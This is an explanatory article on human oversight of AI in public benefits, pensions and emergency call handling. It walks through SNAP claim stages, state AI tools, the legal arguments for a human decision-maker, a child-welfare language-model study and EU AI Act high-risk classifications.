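# Human oversight of generative AI in public benefits, pensions and emergency services

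## How claims and emergency calls are decided, and where generative AI enters

Human oversight of generative AI in public services means the arrangements that let people check, change or stop what the software does when a government uses it to handle claims and emergency calls. Generative AI is software that produces text, speech or images in reply to a request. Most of it runs on a large language model, which is trained on text to predict what comes next and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Benefit offices, pension agencies and emergency call centres all depend on conversation and paperwork, which these models handle best. These agencies also provide services that people cannot get elsewhere. Someone refused food assistance by the state cannot turn to a competitor, as a driver refused by one insurer can.

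The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, is the main food assistance programme in the United States and an example of how a claim works. It aims to raise the food purchasing power of low-income households so that they can afford an adequate diet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025). Roughly 36 million Americans receive it, as Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, and state agencies take and decide applications.

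### A claim, stage by stage

A claim usually starts with a household asking whether it can get help and what it should send in. A language model can answer by chat or phone, in the claimant's own language. The State of Michigan has an AI chatbot on its website, with a notice that the responses are not legal or medical advice. The notice does little for someone who reads that they earn too much and gives up. Because that person has no application on file, there is no refusal to appeal. SNAP benefits run from the date of application, so a household that applies two weeks late because of a wrong answer loses two weeks of benefits, even if it later qualifies.

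Filing the application fixes that date and starts the agency's deadline for a decision, which is normally 30 days, or seven for some households with almost no money. At this stage, a model can translate the form, help the claimant complete it, or extract figures from a photographed pay stub. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that even a slight mismatch in the income a person gives on different aid applications can make them lose benefits for which they qualify.

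The agency then gathers the facts. USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* sets out the federal regulations that require an eligibility worker (a caseworker employed by the agency) to interview a member of the household. The caseworker also asks for proof of income and of any costs the household wants to deduct, such as rent. A model can transcribe the interview, summarise the file, list what is missing and draft the letter requesting it. If the letter lists a document the household cannot find in time, the claim may fail before anyone has assessed it.

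The eligibility decision is mostly arithmetic. In a USDA example using rates for the year to September 2026, a household of four earns $1,500 a month and receives $550 in Social Security. The caseworker deducts a fifth of the earnings, a standard $223 and $362 for dependent care, which leaves $1,165. Housing costs of $700 exceed half of that by $117.50, and deducting this excess leaves a net income of $1,047.50. The programme expects households to spend about 30 percent of their own resources on food, so the agency subtracts $315 from the maximum of $994 and pays $679 a month. This calculation doesn't require a language model, but it does require correct inputs, which come from the earlier stages, where language models are most useful. A model could also recommend a result to the caseworker or, if the agency allowed it, decide the claim.

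The agency then sends the household a notice stating how much it will get and for how many months, or why it was refused. A language model can draft this notice, but if the drafted reason differs from the real one, the claimant will prepare to argue against the wrong reason. Payments are made automatically each month to a card that works like a debit card. Language models have little use at this stage, though a last-minute software flag can delay a payment.

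Later the household must report changes and reapply, in most cases with a new interview at least once every 12 months. A model can compare the new documents with the old ones and flag differences. A household that disagrees with a decision has 90 days to ask for a fair hearing, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair hearings* (2025) requires each state agency to provide. USDA's *Facts About SNAP* also lists the household's right to see its own case file. A model can transcribe the hearing and draft the ruling.

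### A letter that drops out of a summary

With everything else unchanged, USDA's example household would get a larger benefit if one of its four members were 62 and had sent in a clinic's letter showing $235 a month in treatment costs that insurance does not pay. SNAP lets households deduct the medical costs of elderly or disabled members above $35 a month, so this household could deduct $200, which would lower its adjusted income to $965. The housing deduction depends on half of that figure, so it would grow from $117.50 to $217.50. Net income would fall to $747.50, and the benefit would rise by $90 a month, to $769.

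Now suppose a language model condenses a long file into one page for the agency caseworker and leaves out the letter. The caseworker reads the page, enters no medical costs and approves $679. A person made the decision and the calculation is right on the facts entered, but the household loses $1,080 over a year without anyone having considered the letter and rejected it.

A second person's sign-off would not help if they read the same page. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong figures because the summary contains nothing to compare with the original. Someone has to open the file, or the claimant has to know that the deduction exists and ask about it. The loss can be much larger than $90. Able-bodied adults without dependents who do not work or train for at least 20 hours a week can receive SNAP for only three months in any 36, unless their health prevents them from meeting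 the requirement. If the missing letter is the evidence for that exemption, the claimant loses the whole benefit.

Nevada's state employment department tested a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. When staff tried it on old cases, it sometimes referred to the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said in March 2026 that both faults had been fixed.

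### An emergency call

An emergency call goes through similar steps in minutes. A call-taker answers, finds out where the caller is and what has happened, and gives the call a category and a priority, often using scripted questions. A dispatcher chooses which ambulance, fire or police crew to send, sometimes while the call-taker is still explaining chest compressions to the caller. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs.

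A language model can answer an emergency call, as AI call-takers do. It can also translate for a caller who speaks a different language from the call-taker, transcribe the conversation live, summarise it for the crew on the road, or recommend a category. The dispatcher still decides whom to send, but the call's priority depends on its category, which depends on the words on the screen. If a translation turns the caller's word for fainting into a word for tiredness, the call gets a lower priority even though nobody chose to lower it.

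The two services differ in how much time there is to correct a mistake. A SNAP household that wins its hearing gets the missing money, but a hearing can't make up for a ten-minute delay in helping someone in cardiac arrest. A check can help that patient only if it happens during the call, since reviewing recordings later can only protect people in future calls.

### Three kinds of software

Officials and reporters use "AI" for quite different things, and the checks that suit one kind of software can miss the faults of another.

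Rule-based automation applies rules written by people and gives the same output for the same input. The SNAP formula is an obvious candidate for it. When a rule is wrong, the software repeats the error in every case the rule applies to. Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS, introduced in 2013, treated any data discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and averaged a claimant's income when it should have used individual pay cheques. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud cases and found no fraud in 93 percent, as States Newsroom reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

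The people who use fixed rules do not always understand them well. The lawyer Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. De Liban eventually figured it out without the state's help, which was possible because the algorithm followed fixed rules.

A predictive model uses patterns learned from past cases to give a case a score or category, such as a risk of fraud. A high score directs a caseworker to a case but may not identify what is wrong with it. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that real fraud is rare, so developers have little data to learn from and their tools flag innocent people while missing actual fraud. Still, an agency can measure these failures fairly directly by counting how many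 flagged cases contained an error and checking a sample of the unflagged ones.

Errors by generative AI are harder to spot because its wrong answers read as well as its right ones. A clerk who is unsure will often hedge or leave a blank, and a badly scanned form is visibly flawed. But generative AI can cite a nonexistent regulation as fluently as a real one, so the reviewer loses the usual cue that something needs a second look.

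A language model's output also varies because the model commonly relies partly on chance to select each word from a range of likely ones. The same file can produce one summary that mentions the clinic's letter and another that does not. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the request or an update from the supplier may still change the result. An agency can rerun a case to see what a rule-based system did, but rerunning it with a language model may show only what the model does now. The agency therefore has to keep the original output and test the same kind of case many times.

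When a rule-based system refuses a claim, its developers can point to the rule. A language model asked for its reasons generates more text by the same method it used to generate the answer. That explanation may be a sound justification and still omit what determined the result. A reviewer does better to check the explanation against the file and the law than to rely on its agreement with the answer, since the same model produced both.

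### Forms of human oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, so no decision goes out if that person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, as when a supervisor watches live chatbot conversations, and every decision goes out unless that person steps in.

Both terms concern single decisions. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) contrast that narrow focus with oversight of a system across its whole life, from the choice to use AI at all, through design and purchase, to monitoring and withdrawal from use. Even oversight of single decisions can take several forms. A person may keep or change a finished output, use it as one tool among others, or supply information and leave the determination to the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think the broader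 approach suits public benefits better, and they want current recipients to have a say in it. They also concede that existing research does not show which oversight techniques work best in benefits.

There is a good case for overseeing the whole system as well as individual files, because a caseworker with a few dozen files cannot see a statewide drop in eligibility. Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, told Axios that states should try new systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Whole-system oversight cannot replace reading files, however, because statewide figures won't reveal a single missing letter.

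### What agencies were using in 2026

The most visible activity in 2026 was in SNAP, where a 2025 federal law makes states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. By the end of November, states were spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Much of this software is not clearly generative AI.

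Nevada's system is predictive. SAS (2026), a data and AI company, announced in June that the state had chosen it to help reduce SNAP errors. Blake reported that the system cost about $1 million and gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can review the likeliest cases first. SAS says it helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. The company's figure covers only overpayments, so it doesn't show whether the system also finds households that receive too little. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for "machine-learning technology" to reduce the state's error rate, which could mean either a predictive or a generative system.

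It is unclear whether the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses generative AI. The tool combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for both generative and other models. The state health department told States Newsroom that it does not use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases, which rules out a consumer chatbot but not a language model inside the state's own systems. The department also said that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

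The tool's results are also unclear. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that it had made 17,500 reviews in three months. Knezek also mentioned $150,000 in potential payment errors. That sum came from about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 a case, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Blake attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 a review. Both accounts describe only potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

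Other projects clearly use generative AI. In May, Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, which runs on the Claude model. According to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), an agency caseworker types in a policy question, such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, and gets a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps. Code for America stresses that the caseworker still makes the decision. That is true, but a caseworker who relies on a wrong answer will make a wrong decision in good faith, and the citations help only if someone opens them. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* presents the navigator as the first pilot in a full suite of tools. The planned tools for reviewing eligibility documents would be used at the stage where a medical letter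 can go missing.

Axios reported that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini in June to streamline how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Some states were also introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It is not clear from the report whether those chatbots are generative.

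Nevada's unemployment appeals tool, which uses Google's generative AI, comes closest to making the decision itself. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department holds the hearing by video and has it transcribed. The software then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision for an appeals referee to verify. In March 2026 the department expected to start using the tool within weeks. Its contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, so referees may still need to catch errors in up to one in ten.

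A Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, the legal aid lawyer Elizabeth Carmona explained in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. If the referee misses a fact the AI invented, the error may therefore survive an appeal to the courts.

Australia's Department of Social Services has kept generative AI further from decisions. Its staff use generative tools such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise documents, and by July 2026 they were also using speech-to-text software to transcribe telephone calls, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, which follows the department's public statements. The department says that a person checks every output before anyone acts on it and that no AI deals directly with the public. In September it disclosed a character-recognition tool, not described as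 generative, that converts handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. Before making any decision, staff must compare the converted text with the original application, which remains the authoritative document.

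## Why public bodies may owe people a human decision-maker

Nevada hopes that its AI tool for unemployment appeals will cut the time a ruling takes from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The tool drafts the ruling, and a referee who agrees with the draft signs it. If the referee disagrees, they have to revise it and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is much less trouble. A retailer could settle disputed refunds this way without anyone thinking it had exceeded its authority. Lawyers disagree about whether a state owes people more than that and, if so, what.

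Part of the dispute comes from confusing two demands. People who ask for "a human decision" may want a person to decide each case. They may also want an official to be accountable for the system, someone who understands what the software does, can stop it and must explain its failures to a court or legislature. A state can meet either demand without the other. Nevada's referees could sign every ruling while nobody in the department knows how often the software's drafts misstate the law. Another state could renew benefits without any caseworker review and still have a named director who tests the software every month and is held responsible when it fails.

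The case for holding government to a higher standard has five premises. Officials answer to citizens, claimants cannot go elsewhere, the state acts with legal force, statutes give discretion to particular officials, and one faulty system can repeat its error across a whole population. Most of these support making someone accountable for the system, but only the premise about discretion directly supports having a person decide each case.

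### Officials who answer to the public

A bank manager who refuses a loan answers to a board, which answers to shareholders. Regulators watch for abuses such as discrimination, but the applicant has no say in who runs the bank. A benefit agency official, by contrast, answers to a department head, who answers to a minister or governor and to the legislature that funds the agency. Courts can overturn the official's decisions, and the claimant can vote against the politicians at the top.

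Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that automation can undermine the reason for giving agencies power. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress passes some of that power on to agencies. The usual justification is that the world is too complicated for legislators to manage in detail, while agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that relies on software its own staff cannot explain has given up the expertise that justified its power.

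Their main example is the Arkansas home-care algorithm, which replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people in 2016. It cut the care of an amputee because the person had no "foot problems". In court, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants found and often lacked the expertise to detect them.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, see no general legal obstacle to agencies deciding by algorithm. Ministers have never decided most claims themselves. US statutes often give a power to "the Secretary", who leaves the work to subordinates. This is lawful because the Secretary can overrule them. Coglianese and Lehr think the same reasoning covers software, since officials choose its goal, decide what follows from its output and can switch it off. Food safety officials likewise keep their power when they use a thermometer to work out how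 cold to store fish. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further, suggesting that responsible use of machine learning might serve democratic accountability better than current practice.

The thermometer comparison works for the power to switch software off, but less well for knowing when to use that power. An official can check one thermometer against another, whereas Arkansas officials could have withdrawn their algorithm on any day but did not know that they should. Coglianese and Lehr recognise this danger and warn agencies against leaving the design to junior analysts, who may not realise how far-reaching their choices are, while senior officials may not understand the details.

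Coglianese and Lehr's argument also relies on officials stating the software's goal as an "objective function", a mathematical formula for what the software should maximise or minimise. They reason that a precise formula should easily satisfy courts, which have accepted laws that tell agencies only to act in the "public interest". This argument fits the predictive models of 2017 better than it fits generative AI. An agency that buys a large language model gets software that a supplier has already trained, and it states its own goals in ordinary sentences. The agency can test the results, but it has no formula of its own that determines what the model optimises.

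Accountability therefore requires an official who answers for the system and understands it well enough to do so. It does not require a person to decide each claim, just as it never required ministers to decide each one themselves.

### Claimants who cannot leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit can work even if nobody listens to complaints. If a retailer's chatbot refuses valid refunds, customers go elsewhere, and the managers see sales fall even if no customer explains why.

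A household on SNAP has no rival programme to join. It can stop claiming, but the agency loses no revenue when it does, and the government saves money. A chatbot that wrongly discourages eligible people could look like a success because queues get shorter and costs fall. Claimants' remaining option is to complain, which works only if they can reach someone with the authority to change the result. This is a good reason to let claimants speak to a person, though it is much weaker for a retailer with competitors.

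Letting people appeal to a human also has drawbacks. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that the people who ask for human review would be the ones with the best cases. Wealth, knowledge and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Some people whom the software correctly refused would appeal, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. Huq adds that when an undeserving person wins, the benefit could have gone to someone in need.

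Hirschman also noticed that the people most able to complain are often the first to leave. Nigeria's railways stayed bad after lorries took their most demanding customers, partly because the railways were assured of public money. Something similar could happen at a benefit office if claimants with lawyers or fluent English reach a caseworker and everyone else stays with the chatbot. The office would receive fewer complaints, and those it did receive would come from the people the chatbot served least badly.

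Unequal access is still a poor reason to abolish human review, since abolishing it would not help the least confident claimants. An agency can make reviewers easier to reach and have them check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody has complained about. Huq's point about cost depends on the programme. It holds for housing assistance, where there is not enough for everyone who qualifies. SNAP is open to every household that qualifies and applies, so a wrong award costs taxpayers money but does not leave less for other claimants.

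Coglianese and Lehr concede that people tend to see government as more legitimate when it treats them with understanding and empathy, and that reducing someone to data points will seem impersonal even if the result is more accurate. This concession also supports giving people a voice. They want officials to listen to the public while designing these systems, which would help future claimants but do little for someone who has just received a refusal.

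### Decisions with legal force

A benefit agency decides what the law entitles someone to, and its decision stands until somebody overturns it. An insurer's opinion carries no special weight when a customer who disagrees with it asks a court to enforce the contract. A benefit agency can also often recover an alleged overpayment by reducing later payments, while a retailer that thinks a customer owes it money usually has to persuade a court before it can take any.

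Citron and Calo's 2019 essay *The Automated Administrative State* describes computers that ended cancer patients' Medicaid, refused food stamps, removed voters from the rolls, and identified parents believed to owe child support and began collection proceedings against them. None of these people had agreed to a contract they could have declined.

One response is that people subject to this kind of power are owed a correct decision, whoever or whatever makes it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt reject the assumption behind this response, arguing that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or public acceptance. They draw instead on theories of state legitimacy, including consent, democratic authorisation and public reason, the idea that a state must justify its power on grounds that citizens can accept.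 A retired caseworker who correctly calculates a neighbour's benefit has not awarded it, because the caseworker has no power to do so.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, deliberately chose the cases in which it is hardest to argue against human decisions, those where the state coerces people or allocates benefits. In one, Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

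Huq thinks the story is misleading. A reviewer who can override software will correct some errors and add others, so the right comparison is between total errors with and without review. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made its predictions less accurate. Judges' sentences also varied more after the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to depart from fixed guidelines. Huq calls a safeguard that makes results worse "undue process". On this view, the important question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, since even criminal trials tolerate some wrong verdicts.

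Huq is also sceptical that human decisions protect dignity. A claimant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine their failings than to deal with an impersonal machine. The wish for a human decision-maker might also fade, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) likewise suggests that people may one day call for decisions by AI. If Stone and Mittelstadt are right, though, the legitimacy of those decisions does not depend on their popularity.

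Huq's strongest argument is the one about errors, but his evidence comes mainly from predictions, such as whether someone will commit a crime next year, which a probation officer cannot look up. Most benefit claims depend on facts that a caseworker can check, such as last month's rent, the number of hours someone worked, or whether a clinic's letter is in the file. A reviewer with access to the evidence therefore has a better chance of improving the result than a probation officer has.

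An example in Huq's article helps explain the difference. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has another kind of evidence, because the friend would have seen a different colour if the screen had not been blue. Huq accepts statistical evidence for predictions but sees a problem with using it to hold people responsible for something they did. Penalties deter people only if they depend on what those people do.

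This problem can arise in accusations of benefit fraud because they are claims about the past. Huq thinks its reach is limited, since governments mostly use machine learning to predict. Michigan's MiDAS system used averaged income to accuse claimants of fraud in particular weeks, but an average shows only what a claimant earned in a typical week. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averaged income in a similar way.

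These cases show that the state should have evidence about the individual before it takes something away, and that the individual should be able to respond to that evidence. Software could collect some of it. Nobody needs a hearing to receive a benefit they asked for, so the argument for a human decision-maker is much stronger for adverse decisions than for approvals. Huq objects that reviewing only refusals would skew the remaining errors towards paying people who do not qualify. A legislature may reasonably accept that if it thinks a wrongly refused household suffers more than the public loses from a wrong payment.

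### Discretion and the child welfare study

Many statutes give officials some discretion to judge individual cases. A retailer can tell its staff never to give goodwill refunds, but an agency is in a different position if the legislature has told it to consider exceptions. When a law lets an official waive a debt because of hardship, a claimant can expect somebody to consider whether the hardship is real and serious enough.

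One objection to requiring a human decision-maker is that much of benefit law leaves no room for judgment. Huq contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, with a standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably. If a rule lists every fact that matters, a claimant's unexpected explanation is irrelevant and a human has nothing to add. A caseworker who applies the SNAP formula with a calculator, for example, exercises no more discretion than software does. Even a vague standard tends to turn into informal rules after officials have applied it to thousands of people.

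A study of child welfare work shows what is left to decide when rules don't settle a case. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that worried it was supervising some families for too long. Each family normally has a service plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes about visits, calls and other events. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could identify notes showing work on the planned activities.

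The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, because it could run on their own equipment and keep the families' records private. They gave it 6,031 notes from 100 cases, 25 in each of four ranges of length. The model summarised each note and then judged from its summary whether there was progress on an activity. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and took the ambiguous ones to two co-authors who worked at the agency.

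The model did best in short cases. In the results below, Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
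| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model missed relevant notes at about the same rate regardless of case length. In longer cases, it more often reported progress where the researcher saw none, so a supervisor who relied on it might think a family was moving forward when it was stuck. The agency also most wanted help with these longer cases.

Some of the errors had ordinary technical causes. The researchers had removed people's names for privacy, so the model often could not identify which parent a note described. It also failed to recognise a hospital's acronym and the name of a form used in mental health care. A larger model with better instructions would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

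Other disagreements would be harder to remove. One plan said the agency would engage two separated parents with a family mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated to arrange visits with the children. The co-authors from the agency thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, because mediation was outside the caseworker's job. They also thought it could count, because caseworkers often do extra things to build trust with a family. A better model could pick one of these answers, but the agency had not settled which was right.

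The plans also went out of date as new problems arose, so in the longest cases a smaller share of the notes from the later months related to the plan. For example, if a parent was under house arrest and could not leave home to see a child, an activity about positive contact between them no longer made sense. Caseworkers dealt with the new problem before anyone rewrote the plan. A tool that checked their work only against the written plan would have treated this sensible change as a departure from it.

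The study covered one agency and one small model, and the task was to sort notes, not to decide what should happen to a family. It therefore provides little evidence about the abilities of the best models in 2026. It is better evidence that some public decisions require a choice about what matters, and that experienced staff can disagree about that choice. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should support caseworkers' discretion, not replace it.

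Benefit law involves fewer choices like these than child welfare law, but an official may still have to decide whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, or whether repaying a debt would cause hardship. The fact that the law gives these decisions to an official supports having a person decide each case, but it doesn't support having a person do the arithmetic in a SNAP claim.

Huq agrees that governments should not use machines for morally charged decisions, but mainly because of technical limits. In 2020 he saw no reason to think that machine learning could make such decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models can now write a detailed argument about whether a claimant's hardship deserves relief. His objection weakens as models improve, but an objection based on whom the legislature authorised to decide does not. Coglianese and Lehr think Congress could constitutionally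 authorise agencies to use algorithms for administrative decisions. A legislature that wants software to judge hardship can say so openly and defend that choice to voters, but an agency should not make the same change merely by buying a product.

### One error, many claimants

Faulty software can harm everyone whose claim it handles, not just the people on one careless caseworker's caseload. Calo and Citron report that Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public notice and comment required for formal rulemaking. The system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It also refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which violated Colorado law, and made eligibility workers ask applicants whether they were beggars.

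Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, explains why the usual legal safeguards can miss such errors. US administrative law has one procedure for making general rules, in which the public can comment, and another for deciding individual cases, in which the person affected gets notice and a chance to be heard. Automated systems combine the two. A programmer who misreads a statute in effect makes a new rule for the whole state without public comment. A claimant at a hearing may then argue about their own income without knowing that the error is in the code. Citron proposes that officials actively investigate the system as a form of quality control, partly replacing a process that depends on claimants proving it wrong.

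If a bank's lending model wrongly refuses good borrowers, a rival with a different model can profit by lending to them, but households that a SNAP agency wrongly refuses have no other SNAP agency to apply to.

Scale can also be an argument for software. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, from both individual thinking and group decisions. An agency can test one program on thousands of old files and correct it for everyone at once, whereas a prejudice shared by hundreds of caseworkers is hard to find and remove. People are also slow and inconsistent. Two claimants with the same facts may get different answers from different officials, and a household that waits months for a careful human decision needs money for food in the meantime.

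Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies can estimate a predictive model's error rate before they use it. For human decisions, agencies often know only how many were overturned on appeal, which leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appealed. Huq concludes from arguments like these that officials who spend time reconsidering individual cases have less time to test the system, so helping a few people one by one may delay a repair that would help everybody.

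This is a strong argument against relying on individual reviewers to find systematic faults, but a weaker one for denying claimants a review, because agencies sometimes miss the faults too. In Arkansas, people who had lost care, together with their lawyers, uncovered errors that the agency had missed. Huq accepts that individual review may help to diagnose a wider problem. Testing in advance also requires cases with known correct answers, which the Canadian child welfare study shows are not always available.

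In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the common assumption that human judgment is so bad that replacing or assisting it with machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The argument that machines are more consistent than officials is also weaker for generative AI than for fixed rules, because a language model's output varies. An agency could use one faulty system for the whole state and still treat similar claimants differently.

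Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software would not rely on flawed training data and would meet normal industry standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce the right in court. Huq's proposal is closer to Citron's quality control than their starting points suggest, because both would need somebody inside government to examine the software and fix it.

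Coglianese and Lehr also want oversight of the system, and recommend that agencies bring in neutral statistical experts because few claimants or lawyers could examine an algorithm. The main disagreement is over what to offer a person who has been wrongly refused. Huq would rely on audits and a better system rather than a general right to have a human reconsider the case. The arguments from monopoly and legal force suggest that people should have that right, at least when a decision goes against them. The argument from scale adds little to the case for having a human approve every decision, since every reviewer may approve the same error.

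### A credit bureau, a pension provider and a contractor

If these arguments are sound, they should apply to some private companies and not always to government. The monopoly and scale arguments both apply to a dominant credit bureau, which collects records of people's debts and sells reports and scores to lenders. The people it scores are not its main customers and cannot take their records to a competitor, and a single mistake can follow someone from one lender to the next.

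The other arguments for a human decision-maker mostly do not apply to a credit bureau. Nobody elected its managers, it does not decide legal entitlements, and no statute requires it to exercise mercy. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) nevertheless argues that people should be able to challenge automated credit scores. The bureau should have staff who investigate disputed records and someone who answers for the scoring method. Having a person approve every score would add cost without giving anyone a better way to correct a false record.

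A private pension provider is closer to government in some respects. A worker who is still saving may be able to switch providers, but a retired person who has exchanged their savings for an annuity (an income for life) usually cannot. They depend on the company's calculations about as much as someone with a state pension depends on the government's. Most of the calculation follows a contract and requires little judgment, so the annuity holder mainly needs a way to get errors corrected.

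Some workplace pension schemes also let trustees choose which relatives receive a lump sum when a member dies. The trustees may have to weigh the needs of a former spouse against those of a new partner. Even if the scheme is private, the argument for a human decision applies much as it would to a public official, because the scheme gave that judgment to particular people.

A contractor that runs a public service may be a private company, but its claimants cannot go elsewhere, and its decisions can carry the state's legal force. If the duty to provide human oversight applied only to government employees, a state could escape it by outsourcing the work. The Canadian agency in the child welfare study is a non-profit organisation operating under a provincial ministry's rules. The families it supervises have as much reason to want an accountable decision as families supervised by civil servants.

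US courts allow private organisations to assist an agency when the agency makes the final decision. In one case Coglianese and Lehr describe, a court let the federal broadcasting regulator rely on a company called Arbitron to measure radio audiences because the regulator still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. Courts are more suspicious when private parties make the rules, because those parties may serve their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr rightly argue that an algorithm has no such interests, but the company that supplies it does, and a supplier that wants to keep a contract has little reason to publicise its product's errors.

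In the Arkansas case, the algorithm's designers and the software vendors could not or would not explain how it worked. Moon and colleagues warn that restrictive purchasing contracts can prevent public workers from getting information about a model, and recommend models that agencies can run locally. Running a model locally gives an agency more control over its data but does not guarantee that its staff understand the results. Either way, the agency needs a contract that lets it inspect the records, test the system and suspend it, because otherwise its officials can only repeat the supplier's account when a legislature questions them.

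## Which decisions the law reserves for a human

Few statutes require a person to make a particular decision about a benefit or an emergency call. Some set standards for the software and require the agency to appoint someone to oversee it. Others let a claimant ask for a person to review a computer's decision, or ban full automation where an official has discretion. Britain and Australia expressly allow a computer to decide social security claims. Executive policies, such as the US budget office's memo on AI and Canada's directive on automated decisions, can impose stricter requirements on agencies, but a claimant who goes to court usually has to rely on a statute, a regulation or a constitutional right.

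### The EU AI Act and its list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers AI intended for public authorities, or others acting for them, to use in evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits or services, or in granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical crews, or decides which call gets a crew first.

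The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this list. They appeared in May 2026, more than three months late, and were open for comment until 23 June, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They count old-age, survivors', sickness and unemployment benefits as essential, so point 5(a) covers state pensions as well as welfare. It also covers contractors, so an agency cannot avoid the Act by outsourcing the work.

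A use stays on the list even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The table gives examples from the guidelines and from *Essential Services*, a Commission web page for suppliers and agencies.

| What the system does | How the Commission classifies it |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
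| Flags applications for possible fraud or mistakes, which a caseworker then investigates | High-risk |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Gives a caseworker the relevant laws and internal guidance without analysing the case | Exempt |
| Translates an application for benefits | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | Exempt |
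| Listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker judge how severe it is | High-risk |
| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords | Not on the list |

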